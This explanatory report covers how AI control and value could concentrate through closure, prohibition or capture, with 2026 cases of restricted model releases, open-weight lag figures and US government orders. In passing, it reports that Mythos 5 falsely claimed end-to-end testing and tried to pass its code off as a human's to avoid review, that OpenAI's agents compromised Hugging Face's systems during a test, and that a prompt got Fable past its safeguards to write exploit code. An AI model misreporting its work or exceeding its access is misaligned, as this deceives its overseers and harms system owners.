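# Closed, banned or captured AI: how control and value could concentrate, and what open ownership would prevent

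## What do closure, prohibition, capture and open ownership mean?

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide who may use the most capable systems, what those systems do and who receives the money they earn. A small number of companies hold much of that power today. People in AI governance have long worried that the number could shrink further, or that governments could keep the power for themselves. This could happen in three ways. Under closure, the owners of the best AI keep it from almost everyone else. Under prohibition, the law forbids it. Under capture, nearly everyone uses AI, but a few owners hold the control, the income or both. One proposed remedy is open ownership, meaning any arrangement that spreads the right to run, govern or profit from AI beyond a few holders. How well this remedy fits depends on what there is to own, and AI models are an unusual kind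 of property.

### How a model is trained and run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. For a language model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, has the model predict the next token (roughly a short word) and measures the error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of examples, then gives it particular skills and behaviors, such as refusing some requests. Running the finished model does not change the weights. The program converts the user's words to numbers, combines them with the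 weights, and produces an answer one token at a time.

Both steps need compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, and running the model takes about two. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but only about 2 × 10¹¹ to produce one token of an answer. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights needs only the compute to run the model, because the training is already done.

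CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, classes models as open or closed by whether their weights are available. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms, if at all. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the hardware and the skill can download the weights, run them and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models have tended to trail frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The open-weight lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do.

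### The layers of the industry

A company that sells an AI service rarely owns everything it depends on. It needs chips, most of which come from a few firms. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The chips sit in data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Training also takes data and methods. The data may include the output of somebody else's model, and training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one is called distillation. The methods are know-how held partly in code and partly in employees' heads. Training produces the model's weights, and the company builds a paid service around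 them, with its own prices, filters and terms of use. Investors own shares in the company, which give them a claim on the firm but not a copy of the model.

Controlling one layer does not automatically give a company control of the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was founded partly as a counterweight to Google. But in December 2018 its co-founder Sam Altman was still working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published.

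### Three rights inside one word

The owner of a bakery may use the oven, decides what goes into it and keeps the takings. With AI, these rights can easily belong to different people. A ChatGPT subscriber has only the right to use a model. Someone with non-voting shares in an AI company has a claim on its income but no say in its decisions. A regulator who can order the company to withdraw a feature has some control over the model without using it or earning from it.

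OpenAI's founders bargained over these rights one at a time in 2017, when they discussed turning their non-profit into a company. Elon Musk, the entrepreneur who then co-chaired it, sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60% of the equity, according to a text message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as his liaison. He wrote that he would "unequivocally" control the company at first, but that his influence would quickly fall to 25% on a board of sixteen. The post of chief executive was a separate demand. In texts about the proposal, Zilis and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked what power a percentage of the shares carries if the board holds all the power. OpenAI is in litigation with Musk and chose which of these messages to publish, so the selection may flatter it. The question is real regardless, and anyone who proposes to spread the "ownership" of AI has to say which right would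 change hands.

### Four forms of open ownership

**Open weights** spread the right to use a model to anyone who can get the chips. They also spread most of the right to decide how a model behaves, since people can retrain their own copies or strip out the refusals. They give nobody a say over the developer's next model or a share of the developer's income. If anything, they reduce that income. Open models account for 20% of usage by token volume and 4% of revenue, according to figures from the software foundation Mozilla cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Part of the difference is presumably money that users save and that developers therefore don't have for training a successor.

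**Full open source** goes further and requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough about the data for others to study, modify and share the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition, argues that when developers withhold code and data, their early design choices become everyone else's defaults. Those defaults can reach many users, since about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, account for nearly half of all downloads. Full openness spreads more of the right to decide, because outsiders can trace a design choice and undo it, but it does not spread income or chips any further. Many models that people call "open source" don't meet this standard. CSET gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose licence departs from the standard criteria for open-source software.

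Under **shared title or shares**, a public fund, a cooperative or a foundation holds part or all of an AI company, or of the model itself, on behalf of a large group of people. Members share the claim on income, but they share control only if their shares carry votes that can affect decisions. The arrangement may not let any of them run the model.

**Public provision** means that a government or public body pays for models or computing time and offers them to residents, as it might with a library. Use spreads widely, but the public body keeps the right to decide, so the public controls the model only as much as it controls that body. There may be no profit to share, and any surplus goes to the treasury.

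### The three scenarios and the end state

Closure means that frontier models exist but almost nobody outside their owners can use them fully. This includes cases where a company sells the public a weakened version and keeps the strong one in-house.

Prohibition means that the law forbids building, releasing or using capable AI. Its effects depend largely on whom it binds. A ban on everyone, if it holds, leaves nobody with the technology, but a ban on the public alone leaves it with the state and those the state licenses, which would look much like closure to an ordinary citizen.

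Capture can happen without closure. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available but still takes almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. Economists would look for this in the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets; the rest, the labour share, goes to workers. A rising capital share would not prove capture by itself, because millions of people could own the assets.

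Any of these could lead to the concentration-of-value outcome, in which most of the economic value made by AI goes to a very small group that others cannot check. A firm that earned most of the profits in AI would not meet this definition if a legislature could still tax it, split it up or regulate it.

| Scenario | Who may use AI | Who controls it | Who collects the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | The owners and a few chosen customers; others get weaker versions or nothing | The owners | The owners, by using the model themselves or selling to the chosen few |
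| Prohibition for everyone | Nobody, above the legal limit | The state, through the ban | Nobody, from banned systems; sellers of permitted AI still earn |
| Prohibition for the public only | The state and its licensees | The state | The state and its suppliers |
| Capture | Nearly everyone | A few owners, unless they hold only the income | A few owners, unless they hold only the control |
| Concentration-of-value outcome | Anyone from almost nobody to everybody | A very small group that others cannot check | Mostly the same group |

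Each column can change without the others changing. For example, giving everyone access to AI would end closure but change nothing in the capture row, where everyone already has access.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must be locked in, meaning that the distribution of power or values has become very hard to reverse. Their definition counts political, military and ideological power as well as money. The concentration-of-value outcome doesn't require lock-in, so a group could meet it by escaping every check for ten years, even if it then lost its hold when a rival caught up.

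### Where the worry came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes concentrated control in abstract terms. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. One could form if an agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

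Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it could do good as well as harm. It could end arms races, and one that people set up in advance might share the gains more fairly than a group that had won a race. But a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilisation. A badly run state today loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors, and its subjects can see that others live better. A singleton would face none of that pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. The concept concerns only control. A singleton that gave everyone AI and split the proceeds evenly would still be a singleton, even though it would not concentrate value.

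OpenAI's founders saw Google as a rival. In a May 2015 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, the founders announced a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world.

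The central sentence of that announcement survives in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release the same day, with the wording that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy on OpenAI's site now ends at "as possible". The missing "safely" matters because it left the founders room to hold back a model they thought dangerous. An early OpenAI mission page promises instead to spread the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task). A company that kept its model closed and paid everyone a dividend could meet this promise but break the first.

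The need for money strained the arrangement within two years. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, and guessed that reaching AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations on that scale seemed unlikely, which led to the talks about a company. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk, objecting that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had the same fear about Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, and had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI himself. They answered that his intentions could change. He had also assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they argued that a company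 on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, and he resigned as co-chair the following February. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the passage on absolute control from the court case, so OpenAI's publication is not the only source for it.

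Musk sued in 2024, claiming that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. The judge summarised his claim this way in a ruling and said the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring that had made OpenAI's commercial arm a public benefit corporation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

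The judge adopted that verdict, but neither the jurors nor the court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late. Musk has vowed to appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review that follows the filings to August 2026, found no notice of appeal. It also found no ruling on his request for an early final judgment, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. A court-appointed mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

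Musk's remaining claims in the case concern capture more than the founding promise. He and his company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by discouraging investors from funding rivals and by tying up technology and computing in exclusive deals. The judge has voiced doubts about these claims, pointing to "fierce competition" in AI, but has asked for fuller argument before ruling. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies continues in Texas. TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* reports that they have resolved their claims against Apple on undisclosed terms. Their claims against OpenAI still stand.

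## How could the most capable AI become closed to almost everyone?

The most capable AI could become closed to almost everyone without any law requiring it. Whoever holds a model's weights can keep the model in-house, sell it to a few customers, or sell everyone a version with some capabilities switched off. AI companies did all three in 2026, mostly citing safety, and some of their reasons were good. Whether such decisions shut most people out depends on what rival companies sell and how soon an open-weight model can do the same work.

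### Release to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies it had chosen, because it feared what hackers might do with the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that no AI company had launched a new model this way before, and that OpenAI was preparing a restricted cybersecurity product. Anthropic started the programme, called Project Glasswing, with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if their organisation was on an allow-list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies and open-source maintainers with hundreds of millions of users came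 first, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools.

Two months later the public got most of the next version. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The difference is a set of classifiers, programs that check each request for risky topics. When a classifier detects an attempt to break into software, for instance, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and about as well as Mythos 5 in most other fields. A later pair scored almost the same on a test of scientific research tasks, with 75.3% for the restricted model and 74.6% for the public one, Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

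So far, access is restricted by subject. Most users would never notice, but a drug researcher would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model and "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic says it wants to close that gap by vetting biologists.

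OpenAI did much the same in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised the public a version that refuses most such requests. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by members of a programme called Daybreak Blue.

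The danger looks real, and giving defenders a head start is a sensible response. But the restriction also benefits the seller. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and the company that decides who counts as a defender also charges them for access. The owner does not always have final control over access, since US export controls temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5.

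### Use inside the company

Every developer has access to its model before its customers do. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release, and the research group Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or how good the unreleased models are.

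A company that sells access to its model earns a fee for each token. If it keeps the model to itself, it can use the chips that would have served customers for its own research, and its rivals can't study the model. Companies keep releasing models, so selling access seems to have been worth more so far. The income also helps pay for the next training run. That could change if a model became so good at AI research that a month of its research was worth more to the company than a month of sales.

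Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, has proposed a rule to prevent this. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he argues that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. The rule would stop the leading company from using its model to extend its lead. Howard also claims that the frontier would then stop advancing, which is too strong, because a rival could use the model to pull ahead. The rule would also be difficult to enforce, because nobody outside a company can easily see what it runs on its own machines.

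### Terms that keep customers from becoming rivals

With Fable 5, Anthropic did nearly the reverse of what Howard wanted. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 it added a technical limit on Fable's help with frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that spread training over many machines. Under the original text, which Willison (2026) reproduces, users would not see the limit. Fable would still answer, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retrain a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

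AI researchers objected within hours because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and not know it (Fortune, 2026). The researcher Nathan Lambert called any model whose answers get worse without warning "categorically misaligned", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic gave way within two days and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said that it had chosen an invisible limit because a visible one takes longer to build, since users can probe it for weaknesses. The limit remains, but Fable now sends flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8.

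Anthropic says it is worried about speed. It does not want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it says it is unsure how severe this risk is. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considers the limit legitimate even if part of the motive is commercial. That seems fair, since few companies equip their competitors. But the small percentages understate how much the limit could affect competition. The fewer than 0.1% of organisations affected are presumably those attempting frontier development, which would include anyone who might end Anthropic's lead.

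### Cutting off a customer

A developer can also withdraw its models from a customer that depends on them. Cursor, an AI coding program, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Shah and Kalia report that the purchase closed in August 2026 for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said that Cursor would get no future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

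OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI cannot trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI may also have had other motives, since it is fighting Musk in court and sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal from Cursor makes access to models a competitive weapon.

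Individual developers stood to lose little. IDC notes that they can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they pay OpenAI directly, and Cursor also offers Grok 4.5, which it launched with SpaceX's AI business in July. Cursor was more exposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. A smaller company without a parent that makes its own models would have had little to fall back on beyond the notice period.

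### Open developers that stop publishing

Open-weight models limit the damage from all of these decisions, but only while developers keep publishing new ones. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI's table of models lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only as a service. The Chinese technology company Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it sells Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. A developer that is behind gains users and a reputation from open release, but it has less reason to publish once its best model is good enough to sell, because free copies compete with the paid service.

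The retreat is only partial. OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, have each published smaller open-weight ones. A company's closed model is also not always better than its open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the open Qwen model the company had released two months earlier. Still, the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 came from a handful of Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. If those companies stopped publishing their models, the existing open models would fall behind as fast as the frontier advances.

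People also need a place to find open models. Nvidia's 2026 deal to buy Hugging Face would put the main site for sharing models under the company that sells most AI chips. The site's owner could promote some models, charge for downloads, or remove models that a government or business partner disliked. It could not control copies that people already have, and other sites could host the same files where the licence allows it. The purchase therefore threatens the convenience of open models more than their existence. Users depend more heavily on Nvidia for the chips that run the models, as they did before the deal.

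### How far behind open models are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. They calculated each day's lag by taking the best open-weight model available that day and counting back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

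This method favors open models. Because the scores are estimates, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random redraws of the benchmark results, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. If they had required its actual score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so on the stricter test it had not yet caught up with a five-month-old model.

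Other groups have measured the lag on different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the best Chinese and American models in five domains and found DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking skills. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only about as well as the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on longer exercises in simulated networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer measurements, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

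| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
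| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

These readings show no clear trend. The overall lag grew by a month between Epoch AI's two studies, while AISI's cyber lag shrank from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Most of the figures are probably too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that the outside companies that host open models for private testing may degrade their performance. Doubling Epoch AI's four months would give about the lag CAISI found. None of these measurements can include a model its owner has never shown to anyone.

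For many buyers, how far open models lag behind closed ones matters less than whether an open model can do the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. Buyers who need those tasks done could switch to open models if the closed ones disappeared, but someone who needs the best hacking or biology model would have no equivalent.

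### From months to capability

A lag in months does not say how much more the leader's model can do. That also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

*capability gap = rate of progress × lag*

Scores on Epoch AI's scale rose by roughly 15 points a year, from 142 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, a four-month lag would produce a gap of 5 points, but Epoch AI measured a gap of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Much of the difference probably arises because the four-month figure comes from a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up while it is still a few points short. The stricter test's six-month lag would produce a gap of 7.5 points, which is close to the measured gap and about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

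Now suppose that progress triples to 45 points a year and open developers speed up enough to keep the lag at four months. The gap becomes 45 × 4/12 = 15 points, as much as the frontier now gains in a year. With a six-month lag, it would be 22.5 points. The public's free models end up much further from the best ones in capability, even though nobody has restricted anything and open developers are no further behind in time.

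A sudden jump at the frontier has the same effect. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A company or government that tracked only the lag in months could therefore miss a large gap in capability.

### When AI does the leader's research

In the runaway case, only the leader speeds up, whereas the calculation so far has assumed that everyone speeds up together. The leader uses its best model to do AI research, the research produces a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the next round. If the leader doesn't sell the model, or sells it with the research functions switched off, followers have to work at the old pace.

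Even a single speed-up by the leader would lengthen the lag. Suppose the followers start six months, or 7.5 points, behind and continue at 15 points a year, while the leader doubles its pace to 30. After one year the gap is 22.5 points and the lag is nine months. After two years the gap is 37.5 points and the lag is fifteen months. In a runaway, the leader's pace would keep rising, so the gap would grow faster every year.

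In June 2026 Anthropic looked for signs of such a loop in its own work. Its threshold was a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and it did not find one. Mythos 5 scored above the historical trend, but by about as much as Mythos Preview had, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should have pushed each new model further above it. Mythos 5 also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. It once falsely reported that it had tested its work from end to end, and another time it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. According to Anthropic, METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reached conclusions consistent with its own.

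This is decent evidence that no runaway was under way at Anthropic in June, but weaker evidence about the months since. The June finding covers neither Fable 5.1 nor its successor, Fable 5.2, which raised the score on one hard coding benchmark from 32.4% to 49.1%, according to Anthropic. A doubling is also a high threshold. A leader working one and a half times as fast as its followers would stay below it and still widen the gap by 7.5 points a year.

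For now, competition is probably the stronger barrier to closure. In Epoch AI's table for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score within about four points of one another, a gap of less than four months' progress. If one of the four closed its model, most customers could move to another. Closure would hold only if one company got well ahead of the other three, or if all four withheld the same things at about the same time. A shared fear could lead all four to do that. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted the same hacking functions, though no law required both to do so.

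### How followers catch up

Matching a level of capability takes less compute than reaching it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. By the time a follower starts, others have found better methods and shown that the goal is reachable. The hardware needed to run a model at a given level of capability also shrinks. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

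Leaders also slow down. After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress comes to about 0.6 points, so a pause of that length would narrow an 8-point gap only slightly.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may matter more. It gives a follower some of the results of the leader's expensive training for the price of those answers. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suspect that Z.ai used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 this way to make GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Axios says that Z.ai did not respond.

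If Z.ai did copy them, it did not copy all their abilities. Graphistry and the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models on their own cybersecurity benchmarks, but government testers found it weaker. CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, and AISI's results placed it months behind. Distillation probably transfers narrow skills better than the ability to carry out a long task, which would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed further on longer exercises.

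Distillation also requires access to the leader's answers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both on public sale, but a follower cannot query a model that runs only inside its owner's offices or at fifty vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers to screen for distillation attempts. Every measurement of the open-weight lag so far comes from a period when followers could buy access to models at or near the frontier. If the leaders stopped selling that access, the lag could become longer than any of these studies found.

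## How are governments already restricting AI models?

A government can take a model off the market even if its owner wants to sell it. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, and the order stood for eighteen days. Other measures have drawn less attention but may last longer, including a Chinese plan to license the export of large models and a US rule on who may rent advanced chips. These measures all limit who may buy, use, export or train capable AI, but none bans it outright.

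| Instrument | What it restricts | Example from 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | What the government and its suppliers buy | US ban on Anthropic's products, February and March | A judge ruled against it in August |
| Order on a named model | Who may use that model | US directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Blacklisting a developer | Business with that company | US plan to list DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | Not carried out by mid-October |
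| Export control on a class of models | Transfers abroad of any model above a threshold | China's draft of 16 October | Registration in force; no confirmed final rule |
| Control on rented chips | Training of any model that needs those chips | US rule of mid-November | In force; existing operators have until 17 February 2027 |

### Refusing to buy

The US government restricted private companies' use of Anthropic's products as well as its own. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work, so a company that sold boots to the army could not have paid for Claude to write its advertisements.

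In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". NPR expected the government to fight the ruling.

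### The order against Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

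The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Commerce can issue them quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve them.

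Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this worry some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreigner in every country.

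It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa has exported it to Canada. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked this power.

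Commerce could reply that selling Fable's answers gives away some of the technology if a rival can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for an AI model when it doesn't for other software.

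The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warns that foreign employees might be using the models indirectly through internal tools and autonomous agents. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

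### What was wrong with Fable, and what ended the order

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

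If those tests are right, the order barely reduced the hacking ability available in the world. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and a more skilled attacker might have pushed the same technique further. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

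Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable. For four days, the only outsiders who could use either model were those on the government's list. This was a brief case of prohibition for the public only, and a mild one because the public could still buy Opus 4.8 and the best models of Anthropic's rivals.

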